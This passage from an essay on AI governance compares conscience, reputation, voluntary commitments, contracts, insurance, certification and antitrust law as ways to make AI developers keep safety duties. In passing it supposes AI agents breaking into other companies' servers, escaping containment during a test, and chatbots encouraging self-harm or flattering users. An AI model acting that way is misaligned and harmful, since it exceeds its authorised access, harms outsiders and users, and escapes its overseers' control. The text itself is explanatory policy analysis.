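Brennan and Freiman do not refute Kavka's premises about limited knowledge and honest disagreement. They mention that defining a morally perfect person as someone who never gets moral questions wrong would remove the disagreement, but they choose not to rely on that definition. Morally perfect people would therefore still need arbitrators to settle their disagreements, whereas adopting the definition would mean the argument no longer applied to anyone like Alder or Birch.

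The anarchists have a reply to Kant's assurance problem if the problem is about predicting what others will do. Brennan and Freiman think that people in a perfectly just society would come to know that everyone else was just, much as everyone knows that humans are mortal. But Kant's claim was that nobody has a duty to rely on other people's virtue, and an arbitrator whom the parties may abandon when their aims change still has no authority over them. Someone who doesn't share Kant's idea of freedom may think that if everyone reliably complies, it doesn't matter that they could stop.

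A position between Kavka's and the anarchists' is that well-meaning people would need law but not coercion. Lukina (2026), in *Angels, Demons, Us*, quotes the legal scholar Larry Alexander's remark that law answers the problem "not that men are not angels, but that they are not Gods". The paper also discusses Joseph Raz's "society of angels", whose members have more than enough reason to obey the law without the threat of punishment. They still need a legislature because they disagree about values and policies, courts because they disagree about what the rules mean, and remedies for accidents because they can get their facts wrong.

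Raz's angels show that how many companies the arbitrator can bind is a separate question from whether it can use force. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, puts the risk at 2% and has not agreed to arbitration. The ruling against Alder doesn't bind Cedar. A just company might choose to defer to it anyway, but Cedar could fairly ask why an arbitrator picked by two other companies should decide for it. The people a catastrophe would kill had no say in the choice either. To bind Cedar and answer to those people, the arbitrator would need authority from a rule made on behalf of everyone, as a court has. If all three companies were as conscientious as Raz's angels, it would not need police to enforce its rulings.

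## Conscience, reputation and voluntary commitments as deterrents

Guilt, blame and the embarrassment of breaking a promise all make AI developers less likely to neglect safety duties, though perhaps not by enough. Developers have investors to satisfy and launch dates to meet, and some will neglect a duty if doing so is profitable enough. In this they differ from the angels Joseph Raz imagined, who would accept an arbitrator's ruling without police to enforce it.

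*Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell, 2002) treats law and morality as two systems of incentives and asks where society should use each. People who break a moral rule may feel guilty and face disapproval, while those who keep it may feel virtuous and earn praise. Law works mainly by threatening penalties.

Guilt has a big advantage over fines because people usually know what they have done, while inspectors miss many breaches. But there is a limit to how bad guilt can feel, and some people hardly feel it. A court can take a large part of a company's money whether or not anyone there feels guilty.

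Moral rules and laws also require effort and money at different times. Parents and teachers spend years instilling a rule such as "don't lie", which they have to keep simple enough for a child to learn. After that, enforcing it through guilt takes almost no effort or money. A legislature can write a detailed rule much faster and change it the next year, but someone then has to pay for inspectors, lawyers and courts.

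Morality alone should therefore suffice where guilt and disapproval already keep most people in line and the remaining harm is too small to justify the expense of law, as with standing a friend up for lunch. Where people can gain a lot by doing serious harm, as in robbery, it makes sense to use both law and morality. Technical rules that few people feel strongly about, such as filing deadlines, have to be enforced more or less by law alone. Shavell tentatively suggests that societies already use law and morality in roughly this way.

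A formula sums up the comparison. A developer motivated by these incentives keeps a duty if

G < M + rB + pS,

where G is its private gain from neglect, M is the guilt its people would feel, r is the chance that outsiders find out, B is what their blame would cost, p is the chance of a legal penalty and S is the size of that penalty. Morality can do the job alone if M + rB is usually larger than G.

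Shavell expects moral incentives to work less well on firms than on individuals. A company can't feel guilty, and the people in it may each feel only a little guilt. When a company releases a dangerous model after a rushed test, one manager may have set the date, an engineer may have cut the test short to meet it, and the chief executive may not have asked about it, while the company collects the whole gain. Moral incentives may work somewhat better on AI developers than on most firms, because skilled researchers are scarce and a few resignations could hurt.

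### How the five duties compare

Blame from outsiders probably works best for the duty of care for users, because users and their families notice when a chatbot encourages self-harm, and journalists write about it. Conscience and reputation may be enough for lesser failings, such as a chatbot that flatters people about their poems. When a teenager's life is at risk, the harm is large enough that law is also needed under Shavell's approach.

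The duty to keep agents out of other people's systems rests on a simple moral rule, much like the one against burglary, and the owner of a hacked server may well find out. But an OpenAI agent can break into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI having decided that it should. The decisions that matter come earlier, when people choose how much to spend on containment, and it is hard to feel very guilty about that kind of choice.

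A developer that neglects pre-release testing gains time, perhaps several weeks' lead over a rival. Most skipped tests hurt nobody, so usually only insiders know about them, and the deterrent is mainly those insiders' consciences. In rare cases, however, a skipped test could contribute to a catastrophe.

Concern for reputation can discourage companies from reporting incidents. A company that discloses an incident gets bad press that it might have avoided by keeping quiet. The more harshly the public treats companies that disclose, the more a company gains by hiding its next incident. Outsiders could correct this by blaming companies much more for concealment than for the incident itself, but only when the concealment is discovered.

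By Shavell's criteria, the case for law is strongest for the duty to hold back a dangerous model, because companies gain the most from breaching it and the possible harm is greatest. Few people can see how a company judged the risk, even though the release itself is public. The legal penalty could come from a new statute or from damages under existing law.

### Two games between developers

The gain from neglecting a duty also depends on what competitors do. To illustrate this, we now assume that Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers who disagreed about a 5% limit, care only about their own payoffs. Each must either test a new model fully or skip the tests. The table gives Alder's payoff in two versions of the game. Birch's payoffs mirror Alder's.

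| Alder's choice | Birch's choice | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 4 | 5 |
| Skip | Test | 5 | 4 |
| Test | Skip | 1 | 1 |
| Skip | Skip | 2 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch tests, Alder gets 5 by skipping and 4 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both tested.

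Any expected sanction above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the other company does. The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If outsiders detect only 20% of skipped tests, the penalty has to exceed 5, which is everything a company earns when it alone skips testing. A few bad headlines are unlikely to cost that much. Guilt helps because it doesn't depend on detection. If Alder's managers would feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 0.6, the expected sanction only has to exceed 0.4, so a penalty just over 2 is enough.

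Competitors who meet repeatedly can also police each other. Suppose each company tests until it catches the other skipping, and from then on both skip. If each always notices the other's lapses, this threat keeps both testing as long as the next release matters at least a third as much as the present one. If a company notices a lapse only with probability *q*, the required fraction rises to 1/(1 + 2*q*), which is about 71% when *q* is 20%. Lapses are hard to notice, since a company that loses customers can't easily tell whether its rival skipped tests or just built a better model. The threat is also bad for the public, because Birch would carry it out by releasing untested models of its own.

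In the second game, each company gets 5 if both test, and a company that skips alone gets 4. This could happen if an accident at either company would frighten customers away from both. Alder now does best by matching Birch's choice. If Alder thinks Birch will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and skipping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is better when *p* is above one half.

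In the second game, assurance is enough without punishment. A promise might provide it, or an auditor's letter confirming that Birch has run its tests. Ostrom (1999) points out that players in a coordination game have a reason to keep a promise that leads both of them to a better outcome. In a dilemma, a player can gain by promising to cooperate and then taking advantage of anyone who believed the promise.

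Whether law is needed can vary even for a single duty, because it depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by neglecting safety whatever the others do, so someone has to impose a sanction, and law is the obvious candidate if conscience and customers fall short. In an assurance game, each company would take precautions if it expected the others to, and a statute could give them that assurance, but so could a cheaper private arrangement. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, thinks AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which those that ignore safety move faster, spend less and may win market share. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the payoffs, and they could easily change from one release to the next. A developer about to lose its biggest customer may face a prisoner's dilemma while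 a comfortable market leader faces an assurance game.

Both games also include only the developers. If the companies did better when both skipped testing than when both tested, assurance would achieve nothing and neither company would want a rule, however great the danger to the public.

### Promises and fines in the laboratory

In theory, unenforced promises should make no difference in a social dilemma. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, using experiments in which people could make agreements, punish each other, or both. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words.

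As Ostrom describes the set-up, eight people sat at computer terminals and invested tokens over 20 to 30 rounds. Each had 10 or 25 tokens a round, depending on the version. A token in one market earned a safe 5 cents. The other market worked like a shared fishery. A total of X tokens there yielded 23X − 0.25X² cents, divided among the investors in proportion to what each had put in. The group earns the most when X is 36. But each investor gets the full benefit of an extra token and bears only part of the cost, so selfish players should keep investing until X reaches 64. In the 10-token version, that reduces each person's earnings from 91 cents a round to 66.

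When the subjects could not talk, they overinvested badly. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each got 37% of the maximum gain from the shared market. After ten rounds, the experimenters let people in some groups talk face to face before each decision, though the decisions stayed anonymous. These groups got close to 100%, and their members broke the agreement only 19 times out of 368. Subjects could see from the total that someone had cheated but not who, so they scolded the unknown culprit (one complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this often worked.

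With 25 tokens, people could gain more by cheating, and promises alone worked less well. In the versions with fines, people paid a fee to reduce someone else's earnings.

| Rules, with 25 tokens each | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% |
| Talking before each decision | 62% |
| Fines without talking | 39%, or no improvement after fees and fines |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
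| Group agrees on a plan and its own fines | 93% |
| Group has that option but makes no such agreement | 56% |

(Schmitt, Swope and Walker, in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, give somewhat different figures for the earlier experiments, with repeated talking raising the 25-token result from 21% to 73%.)

These results count against the view that promises are worthless without a state to enforce them. They don't show that promises are enough when the temptation is strong, since members of groups that could talk and had 25 tokens broke their word 13% of the time. Fines without discussion achieved little, and some people used them to take revenge on those they suspected of fining them. The best-performing groups combined an agreement with penalties they had chosen themselves. Only 4% of their decisions broke the agreement, compared with a defection rate of 42% in the groups that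 made no such agreement.

The last comparison involves only six groups, four of which adopted an agreement. Those four may already have been more cooperative. The experimenters also ran the system of fines, so subjects could not refuse to pay. Companies that wanted to fine each other would need somebody to collect the fines, and a reluctant company would probably pay only if a court could force it to.

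Schmitt and colleagues made cooperation harder by letting only six of the eight participants talk. The two outsiders took advantage when the others cut back. Members of the talking group cheated more often when they could blame the outsiders for the overuse, and groups that anticipated these problems struggled to reach any agreement. AI developers look more like this group than the earlier ones, since some of their competitors have signed nothing and nobody can readily check how carefully the others test. Even a 4% rate of broken promises, which would be excellent for a fishery, would be alarming for decisions about whether to release a catastrophically dangerous model.

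### How AI companies have kept their promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised internal and external security testing before release and public reports on what their systems could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

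Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents.

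The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. On securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this average, but the company scores it reports work out at 17%.)

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself, and most of the promises did not include a promise to publish anything. The difference probably matters most for weight security, because a company has its own commercial reasons to protect its most valuable files and good security reasons not to describe how it protects them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the security reasons for not disclosing, though they note that at least one company disclosed something on each weight-security indicator.

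Some high scores also mean less than they seem to. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Several got full marks on watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. By contrast, only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Roughly this pattern would be expected if companies keep the promises that suit them, though the study doesn't show what they would have done if they had promised nothing.

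The next large set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including several from outside the United States, signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. On paper, the companies also accepted a duty not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

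The deadline had some effect, though not every signatory published a framework in time. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, along with an update from Google DeepMind. Each company chose its own thresholds, so publishing a framework was much easier than staying within it would be.

Companies can also change their promises. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards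 more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic (2026) calls its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if safety measures fell behind the model's capabilities. In February 2026 the company gave up that unilateral commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Three further versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so outsiders can see what has changed, but they cannot stop the changes.

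OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to what competitors were doing or might do. Companies in the second game would say this if they had lost confidence in each other, which would be fairly hopeful, since better assurance could restore their restraint. But a company in the first game, which would skip the tests whatever its rivals did, has every reason to say the same thing, because blaming a rival sounds better than admitting that.

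Companies' behavior when restraint is expensive is better evidence. OpenAI's halted rollout in September 2026 is one example. On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety measures keep pace with development.

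No regulator ordered the delay, and nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its formal promise to pause. A company can evidently hold back a model without having committed to it. But Anthropic was also calling on the federal government to provide for pauses in training, so it may have hoped that other companies would soon have to follow. The delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if it expected to lose its lead permanently.

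Voluntary commitments have had smaller successes too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company reported finishing in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, judged whether it had met it and announced the result, which is normal for a voluntary commitment. Meeting the goal also gave the company a useful tool.

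### Promises as a step towards law

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as an early step toward law. Good rules are hard to write before anyone understands the risks, and a bad rule can block useful products for years. If a few companies try a practice first, others can copy it once it works, and a legislature can eventually require it of those that refuse. Wildeford cites airlines, whose voluntary safety practices later formed the basis of federal rules. A commitment that becomes common practice may also influence what courts consider reasonable care.

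On this view, a promise can be worth having even if some companies break it, because the breach gives people something definite to complain about. Companies also know that governments may step in if they break their promises. This strengthens voluntary commitments, but it makes it harder to tell whether they would work without law. If a company keeps a promise because it fears a statute, law is already influencing its behavior, and the promise might weaken if the threat went away.

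The officials behind the 2023 commitments saw them as a step toward law. The White House announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The order followed, but Wang and colleagues note that it was later rescinded while the commitments remained. The next big federal step was another set of promises, the 2026 accord. California, however, now requires large developers by law to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Voluntary commitments can therefore lead to law, but sometimes they are only followed by more voluntary commitments.

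A long voluntary stage has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is doing a lot when it has changed nothing. They recommend that future commitments say exactly what counts as fulfilment and require public evidence of it, perhaps through a report after six months. Wildeford expects that binding rules will soon be necessary, because AI capabilities are improving very quickly and a sufficiently bad accident might leave nobody to learn from it. Aviation, by contrast, had decades to turn custom into regulation and could learn from each crash.

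Some companies now make the same argument about themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. If a willing company tries such a measure, legislators can learn what it costs and whether it interferes with the work. They will learn much less about how an unwilling company would behave, and the companies that volunteer may prefer rules that are harder on their competitors than on themselves.

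## Contracts, insurance and private certification

A hospital that buys an AI model can write its own demands into the contract instead of relying on the developer's public pledges. If the model sorts scans by urgency, for example, the hospital can require the developer to test it on the hospital's own records, admit an outside security auditor twice a year, report serious faults within three days and pay for any loss that a breach causes. If the developer breaks these terms, the hospital can sue. The terms can also be more exact than a statute's, since both sides know what the model is for.

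How much protection a customer gets from a contract depends on its bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate, while a village clinic has to accept the developer's standard terms. Customers also don't always want more caution. The Pentagon, for example, refused the limits that Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models.

Even a well-negotiated contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose an agent working for the hospital breaks into a water company's computers. The water company can't sue for breach of contract, because nobody promised it anything. Many legal systems let the parties give an outsider the right to enforce a term, but the parties have little reason to pay for it. Say that better containment would cost the developer $4 million and reduce expected losses by $1 million for the hospital and $20 million for outsiders. The hospital will offer at most $1 million for it, so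 the developer won't provide it.

This limit matters most for the duties to contain agents and hold back dangerous models, because nearly all the potential victims have no contract with the company. Users at least have terms of service, so the limit matters least for the duty to care for them.

### Passing the bill to someone else

Contracts can also move liability away from the company best able to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that frontier developers use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller providers and startups, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

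The usual way to shift liability costs by contract is an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses. A startup that builds a tutoring app on a developer's model might have to give the developer one. If the model then harms a child, the family can still sue the developer, because the family never agreed to the indemnity. But the developer can recover its losses from the startup.

In theory this need not make the model less safe. The startup would demand a lower price for taking on the risk, and the developer could avoid the discount by making the model safer. But that works only if the startup can tell how safe the model is and is able to turn down the deal. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say how common these clauses are. Its model bill would void them when they protect a frontier developer, so legislation would limit what companies may agree to.

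### Contracts that run at machine speed

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for private law. They call contracts a foundational part of the legal solution to AI safety, and think people who look mainly to legislation underestimate how much of economic life contracts already govern.

The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture starts with a register that links every AI agent to a responsible person or company. Companies whose agents deal with each other sign a contract that covers matters such as audits, test periods, insurance and who pays for losses. Some clauses are also written as code. Before an agent acts, a software checkpoint compares the action with those clauses and blocks breaches, such as a payment above the agreed ceiling. If a company withdraws an agent's authority, the agent's credentials stop working, as do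 those of any agents it created under that authority. Other companies' checkpoints then refuse to deal with the agent.

Blycha and colleagues describe a design that addresses a real problem. Two companies' AI agents could make thousands of deals before a lawyer reviewed any of them, and a court could only determine afterwards who had authorized what. However, the claims that the design prevents particular failures still need a formal specification.

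They also acknowledge that the system has limited reach over outsiders. When an agent harms someone who isn't party to the contract, any remedy comes from the common law. A participant with enough means and motive can operate outside the system. Members can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which should work well against an agent that wants to buy something. Refusal does much less against an agent that breaks into a server, because a break-in doesn't require the owner's agreement. Even the register depends partly on statute, because legislation determines whether a withdrawal of authority recorded there counts as notice to people who have signed no contract.

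Contracts could be a foundation for dealings between willing companies, but they can't be one for duties owed to everyone else.

### How an insurer regulates

Liability insurance is also a contract, but it covers claims that people outside the contract may bring, so the insurer has a financial reason to care whether they are harmed.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $500 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million, and the insurer adds $2 million for expenses and profit, so the premium is $12 million. The insurer's engineers then inspect the developer and find that better containment would halve the risk, which would lower the premium to $7 million. If the better containment costs less than $5 million a year, the developer saves money by installing it.

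The insurer can also refuse to sell a policy until the developer installs the containment. It can set a deductible, so that the developer pays the first part of any loss, or exclude a whole category of losses from coverage. After an accident, it can investigate and decline to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms.

But suppose the engineers can't tell good containment from bad. The premium is $12 million either way, so the developer gains nothing by spending on safety. Without insurance, it would have had a $5 million incentive to do so. Insurance can therefore make a company more careless by weakening its incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

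Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.) This can happen only if companies would otherwise be less careful than they should be. A small developer may lack the money to pay for its worst accident, or overconfident founders may be racing for market share. The potential is greatest for rare disasters that hit strangers, because when a product hurts its own buyers, the market already punishes the seller to some extent.

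Whether insurers make their clients safer depends on who the insurers are and what they insure. They put more effort into a few large policies than into thousands of small ones. Specialists do better than generalists, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Competition can weaken insurers' efforts, because a rival can win over a client that the first insurer has paid to make safer.

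Liability law affects how insurers reduce their losses. They can prevent accidents, but they can also help their clients avoid lawsuits. According to research Trout cites, cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damning information about their clients' security. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer that covers a whole industry might even want safety standards to stay low, because courts tend to judge reasonable care by what the industry usually does. Insurers have less to gain from such tactics when liability is clear and strict.

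The evidence from other industries on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. One American study found that drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer were safer to begin with and became 30% safer still. Pollution insurance seems to reduce catastrophic accidents such as oil spills, but it may increase small, frequent leaks. Trout concedes that insurers sometimes fail badly.

### The nuclear precedent

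Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI disasters. At first, insurers would not cover nuclear plants. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Insurers pooled their money so that one accident would not ruin any of them.

Under the current act, the operator of a large reactor buys as much private liability cover as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors each contribute up to a fixed amount. Their liability ends at the combined total, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. Each operator therefore has money at stake in how well the others run their plants.

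American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Trout treats it as a leading example of an insurer that regulates well. But a federal agency also licenses and inspects every plant, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers have contributed to the industry's safety record. The liability cap also gives an operator less financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount it would have to pay.

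A statute created the demand for nuclear insurance and set the limit on liability, so this precedent doesn't show that insurance can replace legislation. Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models because they stay in one place and change slowly.

### What insurers now cover

Few insurance policies have terms specific to AI. A developer may have general liability cover for injuries and property damage, professional cover for faulty work and perhaps cyber cover. In late 2025, Trout reported that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as copyright violations. Standard policies are less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

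Insurers have since become warier. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described them as preparing to exclude AI risk. The same month, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and reported that no state-regulated ("admitted") insurance products replaced the lost cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies.

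Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurance policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers another reason to write exclusions.

Most of this reporting is about businesses that use AI, such as building contractors, rather than the companies that train it. An exclusion isn't always bad for safety, since a company that has to pay for its own accidents has a reason to avoid them, but it removes the insurer's reason to inspect for the excluded risk.

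### A narrow mandate

Trout wants legislators to make frontier developers buy insurance, but only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, and the policy could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurance companies they own, because a captive would do little to correct the developer's optimism.

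Insurers are unlikely to offer this unprompted. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and that they would probably not sell cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

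A broad insurance mandate could easily achieve nothing. If thousands of businesses had to carry $100 million policies with the usual exclusions, insurers would mostly wait for claims to come in before studying the risk. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

One objection to relying on insurance is that nobody knows how to price an AI catastrophe. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, but badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout answers that a government agency would know no more than insurers, and that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage the developer from deploying AI too widely. An insurer can also demand a known precaution without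 knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk.

That answer is fair for disasters costing a few billion dollars. But an insurer that can lose at most $2 billion has no greater financial reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than an equally likely $2 billion one. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover and accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, though precautions against smaller catastrophes may also reduce the chance of the largest. The insurance mandate would also be a safety statute, with inspections carried out by insurers.

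### Certificates in exchange for protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes private inspectors, but would let developers refuse them. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would have to show one of these bodies that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, it could not be sued in tort over customers' misuse of its models.

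Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. The certifiers would assess a company's practices as a whole rather than each model, because models change almost weekly.

Competition between certifiers could, however, reward leniency. Suppose a strict certifier's requirements cost a developer $20 million a year and a lax one's cost $5 million. If both certificates give the same protection from lawsuits, the developer saves $15 million a year by choosing the lax certifier. An insurer that approves a careless client may have to pay for a resulting accident, but a certifier risks only its reputation unless the law imposes a further penalty.

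Ball warns of this "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it, centrally government oversight of the certifiers. If officials could withdraw a lax certifier's authorization, and its clients' protection with it, developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers that looked too easy. The protection also covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose own agent escaped during a test could still face a lawsuit. Much would depend on whether officials could recognize lax certification before an accident revealed it.

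Private parties could set up some of a certification scheme without new legislation. A company can already hire an auditor and publish the certificate. But a contract between a developer and its certifier can't take away a stranger's right to sue, because the stranger is not a party to it. Only the law can do that. Protection from lawsuits is also of little value to developers unless they fear being sued, so the scheme needs tort law as well as a statute.

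### When cooperation needs permission

Ball thinks a certifier could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking competition (antitrust) law if they share it directly. Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model looks similar.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their good and bad effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They usually condemn price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output without this weighing, because they consider these practices very likely to do harm. If two developers agree to hold back their models, a court could treat that as restricting output.

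Private agreements between competitors may violate antitrust law even if their purpose is safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had made a "basic policy" choice in favour of competition, which the society could not reopen by arguing that competition was dangerous.

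Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to pause.

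| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may see an agreement to restrict output |
| Each company separately promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain: it may work like an agreement between rivals, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
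| A law requires the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 appears to belong in the first row. Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers who asked an arbitrator to decide whether their models were too risky to release, would belong in or near the second. They acted as a conscientious company should when it disagrees with a rival about a danger to the public, but they might have broken the law by doing so. The White House accord's signatories probably don't belong in the last row, since the accord requires nothing of them.

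Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models without restricting anyone's output. Even so, Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from useful cooperation, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they allow.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals, who could use safety as an excuse to slow down a smaller competitor or keep prices high. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can pay for safety research. A court might condemn that agreement even if the developers were sincere.

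Felstead suggests that Congress could create an antitrust exception modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, or that the agencies could issue guidance. Guidance would be quicker but protect companies less. State attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases, so even if a federal agency promised not to sue a company, a customer or competitor could still sue it, claiming that the delay had cost them money.

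## Professional codes and industry self-regulation

Contracts bind companies, but the people who build AI models could also bind themselves through a professional code, as doctors and engineers do. In many places, nobody may put up a bridge until a licensed engineer has signed the drawings. If the engineer refuses because the design seems unsafe, a manager can't sign instead. An AI company, however, can release a model even if its safety engineer refuses to approve it.

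### Why doctors obey their code

A doctor spends years learning what other doctors consider good practice, and then needs a licence to work. The licence gives the profession's code most of its force. If a disciplinary board can end a doctor's career, the doctor has a strong reason to follow its rules and a good excuse for disobeying an employer. Sharma (2025), a legal scholar who wants the state to license AI engineers, gives the example of a hospital that tells a doctor to see twice as many patients a day. If the doctor could do that only by neglecting some patients, the hospital is asking for malpractice, and the doctor can refuse.

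Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the profession's standard of care. Patients can sue a doctor for it even if they signed away the right to sue.

Professional discipline can also help where many people each do a small part of the work and nobody feels very guilty about the result. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change by word of mouth, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer argued before a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers that everyone answered only for their own part of the design. The committee held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design answers for all of it. Sharma suggests the same rule for AI, making whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. One named person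 would then have to decide whether a shortened test was good enough.

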